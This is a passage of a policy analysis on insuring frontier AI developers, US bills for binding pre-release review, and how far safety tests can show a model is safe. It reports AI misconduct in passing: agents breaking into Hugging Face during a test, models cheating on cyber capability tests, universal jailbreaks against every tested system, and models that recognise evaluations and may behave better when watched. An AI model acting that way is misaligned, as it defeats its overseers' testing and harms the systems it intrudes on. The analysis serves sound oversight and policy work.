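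The broad version would produce many small claims for insurers to learn from and would help people harmed by a small firm with no money. But Trout prefers the narrow version, partly because insurers inspect large clients more carefully. His proposal would cover catastrophes and would not let a developer satisfy the law with a captive insurer that keeps all the risk inside the company. Its weakness is that an insurer with only a handful of customers has very little chance to spread its losses.

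Weil's version also concentrates on frontier developers. The government would set the minimum cover for different circumstances and check that insurers could pay, while the insurers would decide what precautions to require. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. A policy would cover the developer as a whole, so ordinary updates wouldn't need a new contract. If a model had abilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated, the insurer would reassess the risk.

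Weil's view that the government could run this system without its own AI experts seems too optimistic, because someone has to decide whether a particular kind of model needs $1 billion of cover or $20 billion. That depends on how much damage the model could do, which is what the insurers are supposed to work out. A simple rule based on computing power would avoid this judgment, but it would require the same cover for safe and dangerous models of the same size.

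Weil also argues that if a developer can't afford its premium, the system is working, because the price shows that the project isn't worth its risk. That would be true if the price were about right, but if it could be off tenfold in either direction, a high premium might show only that the insurer was too cautious. Competition normally brings such prices down, but it may not when only one or two insurers are willing to cover frontier developers. Weil's published biography lists no job with an insurer, so he has a less obvious commercial interest in the idea than some of its other supporters.

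In September 2026, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist proposed addressing the shortage of willing insurers with a mutual, through which AI developers would insure one another. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have rival developers review incidents, and pay for shared safety research. If five members each contributed $4 billion and one caused a $20 billion loss, the other four would cover $16 billion of it. Members would therefore have a strong reason to check whether their rivals were being careless, and they have the expertise to do so.

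Shipowners have insured one another through mutuals for about 170 years, and these now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. But there are far fewer frontier developers than shipowners, and their losses could be more closely linked. One ship rarely sinks because another did, whereas a mutual with five AI developers would have trouble if they all used a similar technique that failed in the same way. The members might also set standards that suited their own methods and made it harder for a new company to join. If the law required membership, a company that was refused would be kept out of the market.

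All three of the proposal's authors work for AIUC. According to Fortune (2025), Kvist, its chief executive, was Anthropic's first product hire, and Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, which tests frontier models. They know the industry well but stand to gain from a larger insurance market, which is a reason to check their estimates of how much safety insurers can provide.

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposed combining compulsory private cover for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for rare, extreme losses. This is a sensible way to divide the risk, but private insurers usually handle recurring losses well and may not need a pool for them.

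### Who pays for the largest losses?

Investors outside the insurance industry are one source of extra money. With a catastrophe bond, they put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly return called a coupon. If a disaster meets the bond's definition, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the damage. If no such disaster happens before the bond ends, they get their money back. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

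AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which Weil co-wrote, gives a rough calculation that assumes investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want an extra return of four to six times that amount on top of that, making the coupon 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article suggests that the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

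The first bonds would therefore add much less than conventional insurers might eventually provide. Nobody has evidence for the 2%. If the true figure were 20%, investors would lose money on average, and if it were 0.2%, developers would be paying 50 to 70 times the expected loss. The article treats a failure to sell the bonds as a sign that AI may be more dangerous than people assumed. Investors might also stay away because they couldn't understand the bond, or because an AI disaster would probably hit their technology shares at the same time.

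Defining a disaster is also difficult. If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, victims may wait for years. Paying when a measurable event occurs, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of computing power, would be faster, but the event may not match the harm. The article suggests setting the money aside after the measurable event and paying it out once a court confirms liability. It also proposes that developers with better ratings on an independent safety index pay a lower coupon. Such an index could help with ordinary insurance too, but someone would first have to build one that investors trusted.

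A second source of money is the rest of the AI industry. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer can't fully pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers must pay the rest. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which officials might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman, a law student who held a fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI, modelled the idea on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

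Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets does $200 billion of damage. It pays everything it has, and $150 billion remains unpaid. If the other four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the industry's remaining risk, they owe $60 billion, $45 billion, $30 billion and $15 billion. The victims recover all their losses if every developer can pay. If the developer that owes $30 billion has only $20 billion, it also goes bankrupt, and either the others pay more or the victims receive less.

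This would give developers a strong reason to watch one another, and Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on audits or form a mutual insurer. The main difficulty is fairness, because computing power and revenue measure a developer's size better than its care. A careful large developer would therefore pay more than a careless small one. The rule might also discourage new companies, since they would become responsible for their rivals' mistakes.

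Friedman recognises that a developer might take more risks if its rivals had to pay. He would reduce this moral hazard by making the responsible developer use up its own money first. But he considers exceptions, for instance if the developer was close to an important safety breakthrough and its failure would set that work back. I would be wary of this exception, because nearly every developer could claim to be close to such a breakthrough, and a developer that expected a rescue would have less reason to avoid a disaster.

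The last source is the government, which can provide a public backstop by promising to pay losses above what private insurers cover. The best-known recent example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led insurers to stop covering terrorism. The act requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, but businesses do not have to buy it. After a large attack, each insurer pays claims up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $5 billion in those premiums and $10 billion in claims would pay the first $1 billion and $1.8 billion of the remaining $9 billion. The government would pay the other $7.2 billion.

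The Treasury recovers some or all of its money through later charges on business insurance, depending on the size of the loss. Total payments under the programme stop at $100 billion a year. Insurers could be more willing to cover frontier developers under a similar programme, because they would know the most they could lose. Weil supports something like it for harms too large for insurers to cover, and notes that Congress could choose a different limit.

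An AI developer has more control over its risks than the owner of an office building has over terrorism, because the developer decides what to build and when to release it, so cheap government cover would encourage developers to take more risks. The AIUC report warns that the terrorism programme works as a subsidy and may have encouraged carelessness, according to Allen. He therefore prefers a layered system closer to the nuclear one. The report's rough version has about $500 million of private insurance, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, and then the government.

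With a pool of $20 billion and no limit on public money, the government would still pay about 90% of a $200 billion disaster. For the worst losses, this would be public insurance with a fairly small private contribution. Allen argues that a backstop would cost nothing if private insurers turned out not to need it. But even an unused backstop could make developers less careful, unless they pay for it in advance.

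Trout addressed this in 2024 by proposing a compulsory government scheme that would charge each developer a fee according to its risk. In the earlier example of a 0.01% yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the fee would be $1 billion a year. The government would estimate that probability by surveying experts, including people at the developers. It would score their answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The method is supposed to make honest answers score best even when nobody can check the true answer, but honest experts can still all be wrong.

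Any backstop must also define the event that activates it. The drug maker Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack was an act of war, which the policies excluded. About $1.4 billion depended on the answer, and they settled in January 2024. It may be even harder to say what happened with AI, because the same faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses over several months. Allen wants the law to specify the kind of failure, the size of the loss and the official who certifies it.

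The table compares the main designs. Several could be combined, with a private policy paying first and one of the others covering losses above that policy's limit.

| Design | Who must take part | What it covers | How much it could pay | Who pays above that | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, shallow requirement | Businesses that sell or use high-risk AI | Everyday losses | A few million dollars per business | The business, if it can | Yearly renewal |
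| Narrow, deep requirement | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic third-party harm | Perhaps $20 billion per developer | The developer, if it can | The insurer's monitoring |
| Weil's requirement | Frontier developers | The insurable layer | At least a minimum that government sets | Other developers or the government | New training run, release of weights or unexpected abilities |
| Mutual insurer | Frontier developers, as owners | Harm that any member causes | What members contribute, plus reinsurance | The responsible developer, if it can | Incidents at any member |
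| Catastrophe bonds | Frontier developers and willing investors | Events that the bond defines | $350–500 million in total at first | The developer, if it can | A change in the safety index |
| Shared residual liability | All frontier developers | What the responsible developer can't pay | As much as the industry owns | Nobody | Changes in computing power, model size or revenue |
| Layered public backstop | Developers, insurers and government | Catastrophes that an official certifies | Tens of billions, then public money | Nobody, if the law sets a limit | New data on incidents |

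To make developers safer, I think the best starting point is a narrow insurance requirement that grows as insurers learn to provide more coverage. It could begin at a few hundred million dollars, an amount at least one developer has already bought. That wouldn't change much at Google or Microsoft, but it would establish inspections and give insurers access to information before the required coverage became large. Shared liability for losses above the policy limit would change behaviour more than a free public backstop, because developers would still be paying.

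### What the law requires

No government appears to have required frontier developers to carry liability insurance by December 2026. The European Parliament came close to proposing such a requirement in October 2020, when it asked the European Commission for a law on AI liability. Under the Parliament's draft, operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable for the harm their systems did and would have needed insurance. The draft capped compensation for each event at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. The requirement would have applied broadly, to systems such as delivery robots, but with caps this low it would have paid for little of the harm from a disaster at a frontier developer.

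The Commission proposed a weaker approach in September 2022. Its AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims to get evidence and prove what caused their harm, but it left compulsory insurance for a later review. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A separate EU law on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and AI. Injured people won't have to prove carelessness under that law, but they will generally have to prove a defect. The law doesn't require manufacturers to have insurance.

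Self-driving cars show how a requirement for AI can work when the losses are manageable. California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to have $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee. In Britain, a 2018 law makes the car's insurer pay people who are injured while the car is driving itself, so victims don't first have to work out whether the software or the owner was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A law for frontier models could copy this arrangement, even though the amounts would be much larger.

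China has tried to make AI insurance more available. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines that named AI as a priority for specialised insurance and called for a national system of risk reserves. The guidelines aim to help companies adopt new technology, so they have more in common with Allen's proposals than with Weil's. But the guidelines could still support a future insurance requirement by giving insurers more experience with AI claims.

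American supporters of stricter rules have concentrated on liability itself. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm could come from one event or add up over 12 months, so the bill could cover a long series of smaller frauds or accidents that the state laws on frontier models would miss. A developer couldn't make its customers pay by contract or defend itself by claiming the model had acted on its own.

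The bill would make cover easier to price because the insurer would no longer have to predict whether a court would find the developer careless. It would also make pricing harder, because a developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those involving versions that other people had modified. The developer couldn't recall the weights, and an insurer that sold it a one-year policy could refuse to renew. The institute's summary of the bill doesn't include a duty to insure, so victims could still face a developer that couldn't pay the damages. An insurance requirement would fill that gap, but lawmakers would need to decide who provides the cover in the later years.

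The Trump administration has turned to existing liability law, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks thought would work better than new rules, Eastland reports. On 9 October 2026, a new federal task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences. But American courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the business using the model.

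That uncertainty makes insurance both more valuable and harder to sell, and existing law does not require developers to carry it. Congress or a state could make developers liable for a defined set of harms and require a modest amount of coverage for those harms. The required amount could rise as the market grew.

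## How would a binding review before release work?

A binding review lets the government stop a release, while an insurer influences it through the price of cover. Suppose a developer has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 computing operations and wants to release it on 1 March. The developer's own tests show that the model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, including software that hospitals and power companies use. Whether the release could go ahead would depend on which of several proposals had become law, and none had by early December 2026.

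### The proposals and their status

The oldest of these proposals is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme, and would bar any developer that refused from releasing its model.

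Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. The bill went from discussion draft to introduction in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress (*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill went to House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in September. Trahan released a revised version in November (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026), but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

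Two stronger proposals followed. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December. Maloy is a Republican and the other two are Democrats, so SAFE was the only one of the three newest texts with support from both parties. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare both proposals with the revised FRONTIER Act and rate SAFE the strongest.

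Anthropic also wrote a draft bill and circulated it to lawmakers. Politico published a leaked copy in October 2026.

| | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines the model or developer | Must the government approve release? | Who must make the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Introduced September 2025 | Department of Energy | No, but the developer must take part in testing | Nobody |
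| FRONTIER (July) | In House committees | Private organisation that the government licenses | No | Government, to block |
| FRONTIER (revised) | Released in November | Private organisation | No | Government, to block |
| MONITOR | Introduced 3 December | Private organisation | Yes | Developer |
| SAFE AI | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | No general licence, but models must meet government standards | Developer on the standards, government to block |
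| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October, not introduced | Private evaluators that certify themselves | No | Government, before a judge |

Senate leaders were also negotiating. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft that would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly preparing a bill, but in October Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, thought a deal was a long way off.

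The newest bills would leave states more power to regulate. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill targeted. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

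### Which models come in, and when does the government find out?

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, the threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as in the three state laws. Any developer above it must publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. Further duties depend on the developer's revenue and its spending on AI over the previous three years:

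- With more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, it must also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an auditor every year.
- With more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, it must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to check whether the developer's safety measures are good enough.

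A developer has to pass both tests to reach a tier, so a company that had spent $12 billion on training but sold almost nothing would need neither a framework nor a verification organisation, even if it had the most capable model in the world. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This restriction is strange because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power.

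Suppose the developer in the example is in the top tier. Its verification organisation would probably know about the model well before 1 March, because it monitors the company continuously. But the developer only has to publish its report on the model before or at release, and there is no waiting period, so officials could receive the report on the same day the public gets the model.

A licensing regime such as MONITOR needs earlier notice, because the developer can't release a model until it has an answer. SAFE would test models even earlier, before the company's own staff use them. This is justified because a review timed to public release would not cover what happens inside a company before then, such as the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. FRONTIER does cover internal use, through the verification organisation's assessments and a summary of the risks that the developer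 must send to the Commerce Department every three months.

### What can the reviewers see?

A reviewer who can only type questions into a finished model learns much less than one who can read the developer's test results and interview its engineers. The FRONTIER Act entitles the verification organisation to access unredacted documents, staff and systems whenever it reasonably needs them. The developer can impose security rules to protect its trade secrets, but the organisation must report any serious limits on its access. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy ask for the model's code, training data and weights.

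SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies. Schiff had praised a similar idea in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), calling for "truly independent monitors" and a law requiring them at every company. His own bill instead relies on verification organisations, as FRONTIER does.

Verification organisations have a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. FRONTIER addresses this mainly through licensing. The Commerce Department must revoke an organisation's licence if the models it verified turn out to be too dangerous, unless the organisation had found the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives organisations a reason to record any problems they find. The threat is weaker if only one or two organisations can do the work, since revoking a licence would then leave some developers with nobody to assess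 them.

The bill also protects these organisations from nearly all lawsuits. People harmed by a catastrophe could sue only over death or serious physical injury. They would need "clear and convincing evidence" of wilful misconduct, so an organisation that was only careless would owe them nothing.

### What standard must the model meet?

FRONTIER requires verification organisations to judge a developer's precautions by a cost-benefit test. The precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. In the earlier release example, where the break-even probability was 2.4%, the precautions would be adequate if they kept the chance of disaster to 1%, but not if they left it at 3%. The test is slightly lopsided because it counts all the benefits but, like the state laws, only very large harms from a single incident.

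Failing the test doesn't stop the release. The verification organisation reports at least every six months on the developer's safety measures as a whole, so the developer could release a model and replace it between reports. If the organisation finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the organisation then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to respond, but none for proposing too little. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

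Under SAFE, by contrast, the government sets safety standards that models have to meet. Writing them is the difficult part because officials would need to specify, for example, how much help with a cyberattack is too much. That depends on how well tests can measure the help a model gives. Anthropic's draft would never allow the Commerce Department to define a safe model or set standards for the people who evaluate one.

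### Who must prove what?

Suppose the results for the example model are worrying but inconclusive, and experts put the chance of disaster between 1% and 5%. Under MONITOR, the model stays off the market until the developer gets approval. Under FRONTIER, the developer can release it on 1 March unless the Commerce Secretary steps in. Each bill leads to the same outcome if the reviewers are slow.

The bills therefore disagree mainly on whether the developer must show that its model is safe enough or the government must show that the model is dangerous. SAFE combines the two. Maloy said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide use, but the Commerce Secretary would have to decide to block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

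Supporters of a licence can argue that the developer knows its model best and can investigate it most cheaply, but has little reason to do so if it can release the model without evidence, as with chemicals in the United States. FRONTIER partly solves this by giving verification organisations enough access that the government wouldn't have to build its case from the outside.

The counterargument is that an official who can block a model by doing nothing has a lot of power. The executive branch's existing reviews have already raised this concern. Five Democratic senators, including Schiff, complained that the reviews were unpredictable and their standards opaque, according to Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration* (2026). Schiff's licensing bill could make the process more predictable by putting it into law, but it would still be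 hard to stop a nervous official from asking for another test.

How much each side has to prove may matter as much as who has to prove it. At a hearing under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary needs only "adequate evidence" for an order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief. A developer might prefer a licensing regime with an easy test to a system in which the government has to prove so little.

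The government would have a harder time showing that the risk is "imminent", which FRONTIER defines as "present or impending". If the example model could help attackers as soon as it came out, the Secretary would have a strong case. The case would be less clear if a model would help a skilled person build a biological weapon over the course of a year, but nobody knew of anyone trying. Lawyers could argue about whether that risk is impending, and the bill sets no probability threshold that would settle the question.

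### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft would allow a block only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Those figures are almost the same as FRONTIER's. The important difference is that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order instead of issuing it itself. The department would have to make a detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

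In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, says he thinks the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, because it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the judge must consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but isn't told to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

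Another weak point is that the evaluators would certify themselves, without a licence or any official standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department tighten the federal rules, so only Congress could strengthen those rules later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

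After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested future proposals would deal with some of the other problems. He conceded part of the criticism and didn't defend the role the draft gives to the courts. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security, and with ways of handling models that escape containment or automate AI research.

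It would be safer to let an order suspending a model take effect immediately, and have a court review it within a few days, than to require a judge's permission first. Courts can act within days in an emergency, but a technical dispute over a new model could easily take weeks, and attackers could be using the model all that time. There is still a reasonable case for involving a judge, because a company whose model is suspended would want someone independent to check the evidence. In June 2026, for example, the government issued an export control order that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide, without first carrying out a systematic evaluation.

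### The decision and the appeal

A reviewer can choose something between a full release and a ban. An order under the FRONTIER Act can apply only to particular users, purposes or means of access, or only until a missing safeguard is in place. The Commerce Secretary could let hospitals and power companies use the example model to find flaws in their own systems, and keep it from everyone else until those organizations had time to fix the flaws. Such restrictions make both kinds of error less harmful, because some people get the benefits while officials are still learning about the danger.

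The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but could skip this if the danger was too close. Suppose the order arrives on 1 March:

1. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing.
2. If it waits until that day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. An official whom the Secretary chooses may run the hearing.
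3. The provisional order expires on 15 April at the latest, 45 days after it began.
4. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days. If it starts on 15 April, it expires on 14 July.
5. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but needs a new written finding based on the facts at that point.

The model could therefore be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify the order again. The developer could apply for an earlier release, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. Anyone who broke an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day and, if the violation was wilful, up to ten years in prison.

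The developer can challenge the order in court only after it becomes final, though it can argue at any time that the law is unconstitutional. It would sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and the order would normally stay in force during the case. The judge would decide only whether the Secretary's decision was lawful and properly reasoned. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the judge would decide everything from scratch before any block began.

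FRONTIER would give developers one valuable protection by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use export controls for that purpose.

### Reviewing the model again after it changes

The public can learn little from a March approval about what a model can do in September if the developer keeps changing it. FRONTIER requires a new report after a "substantial modification", such as a new feature that calls for another risk assessment, or a decision to release the weights. The Commerce Department can also order an extra assessment, and the verification organisation must report within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

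Releasing a model's weights deserves the most scrutiny because nobody can take them back. An emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the model and works alone. The order also covers versions that the developer has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, as well as later models trained largely on the blocked model's outputs. Otherwise, a developer could get around an order by using the blocked model to train a new one.

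A review at release also comes late if AI systems are designing their own successors. The revised FRONTIER Act adds this kind of self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. SAFE would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve, or the resources that go into them, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Setting such limits would be a much bigger power than approving finished products, and officials would need a way to measure the growth in capabilities before they could limit it.

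### Who has the staff to do it?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests frontier models that developers submit voluntarily. In *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the centre-left Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that this testing should be compulsory and that models that fail should not be released to the public. His main objection to the voluntary system is that developers can withdraw at any time, while the White House can still block a model through other powers. He therefore sees a legal process as a way to make an existing veto more predictable.

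Sexton also criticises FRONTIER for never requiring anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. A verification organisation must contact the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, but without such a finding there may be no decision. He would accept either CAISI or verification organisations as the reviewer, as long as somebody makes that decision before release.

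He supports his case by writing that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. This is true of medicines and nuclear reactors, but American car makers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and regulators mostly check afterwards. Cars are therefore a better precedent for setting government standards than for requiring government approval before release.

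CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Sexton considers too small to assess models systematically. He wants at least $100 million a year, and the conservative America First Policy Institute also supports that figure. Suppose five developers each submit four new models or major changes a year. If CAISI spent its whole budget on those 20 reviews, it would have $750,000 for each, compared with $5 million under Sexton's proposal. A company that had just reached FRONTIER's top tier would be spending an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so four $5 million reviews would cost about 0.6% of that. Developers could easily pay for the reviews through fees, but CAISI might still struggle to hire people whom those developers also want to employ.

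The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one policy blueprint, also argues that a requirement to pass a review is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. If CAISI lacked the capacity to keep up, the consequences would depend on who had the burden of proof. If developers needed a licence to release a model, CAISI would either delay safe models or approve models without reviewing them properly. If the government had to justify blocking a release, it would miss some dangerous models.

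The choice between public and private reviewers is closer. Sexton thinks CAISI could use classified information more easily, but government agencies can be slow, and a president could interfere for political reasons. Verification organisations might be quicker and more independent of the White House, but less independent of the companies that pay them. The institute counts only about five frontier developers and suggests government testing might be faster than creating a new private industry. With so few customers, that seems right, at least at the start. Even FRONTIER would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether there are enough verification organisations and how independent they are, which reflects some doubt about the private market.

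### How soon could it start?

The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write FRONTIER's rules for verification organisations. Once the department licensed the first available organisation, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one. Under SAFE, most requirements would take effect after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

The congressional calendar adds to the delay. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after Democrats take control. If Congress passed SAFE in March 2027, most of its review process would begin in September 2028. Developers could release several generations of models before then. SAFE's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but it would be the only power the government had over those models.

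## Can tests before release show that a model is safe enough?

Tests can show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can show that it is safe. They cover only a small part of what a model can do, and conditions in real use may be different. Under any of the bills before Congress, an official, a private verification organisation or a judge would have to assess a model largely from test results.

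### What the tests measure

In a capability test, testers give a model harmful tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record whether it succeeds. They usually turn off the model's safeguards to measure the ability itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies. All the policies METR first studied used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon.

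Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get round a model's protections. In December 2025 the UK government reported that its testers had needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak" (a general way past the safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Someone therefore has to decide how much effort an attack must take for a model to count as safe enough.

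Behaviour tests give a model an opportunity to cheat, deceive or exceed its instructions, to see whether it does.

| Type of test | What a good result shows | What a bad result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | These testers couldn't get the model to do the task | The model can do the task |
| Safeguards | An attack takes at least this much skill and time | At least one attack works |
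| Behaviour | Misconduct is uncommon in situations like these | The model misbehaves in some situations |

A high score on a capability test can mislead, because a model that cheats may get one without having the skill the test was supposed to measure. *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of publications from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability tests.

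### How much should a pass reassure a reviewer?

The release in the earlier example had a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage and would bring $12 billion of benefits, so a reviewer should refuse it if the chance of disaster rises above 2.4%. Suppose a test fails 80% of the models that would cause the disaster and 5% of the models that wouldn't. Out of 100,000 models with the same 1% risk, 1,000 would be dangerous. The test would fail 800 of those and 4,950 harmless ones, so a model that failed would have a 13.9% chance of being dangerous.

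Now suppose most of the dangerous models behave well whenever there are signs of a test, so only 20% of them fail the test.

| | Test fails 80% of dangerous models | Test fails 20% of dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster after a pass | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Chance of disaster after a fail | 13.9% | 3.9% |
| Average gain per release from blocking the models that fail | $3.3 billion | $0.4 billion |

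Passing the weaker test is almost no evidence that a model is safe, because it only lowers the estimated chance of disaster from 1% to 0.8%. But failing it still justifies blocking the release, and using the test is better than releasing every model untested. A weak test is therefore more useful to a government that must justify blocking a release than to a developer that must prove its model is safe.

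Rare failures are hard to find by testing. If a model completes 300 test tasks without misbehaving, a reviewer can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of similar tasks. But a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks has a 74% chance of passing all 300. At a million tasks a day, it would misbehave about 1,000 times daily.

### Users may get more out of a model than the testers did

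Standard tests limit how much computing power a model can use on a task. When UK AISI raised those limits, its measurements of the models' capabilities and overall rate of progress both changed. Results also depend on the software around the model, known as "scaffolding". A model that can search the web, run code and check its own work may succeed at a task that it fails when it can only answer questions. In its summary of AISI's first trends report, the trade association techUK highlights scaffolding as a key factor in what the best systems can do.

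A reviewer might have a few weeks and a fixed budget, while users have as long as they like and can share what works. The reviewer can partly make up for this by running the same test at several budgets. If the score stops rising as the budget grows, it is probably near the model's limit with current tools. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the reviewer knows only that the model can do at least this well.

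### Models often suspect a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning often mentions that the situation might be a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases during an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

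The model may have behaved differently in fewer than 96% of cases. Anthropic has a narrower measure, based on the model's internal activity, of whether awareness of a test influenced a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that this happened in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reviewer can't tell how far to discount a good result.

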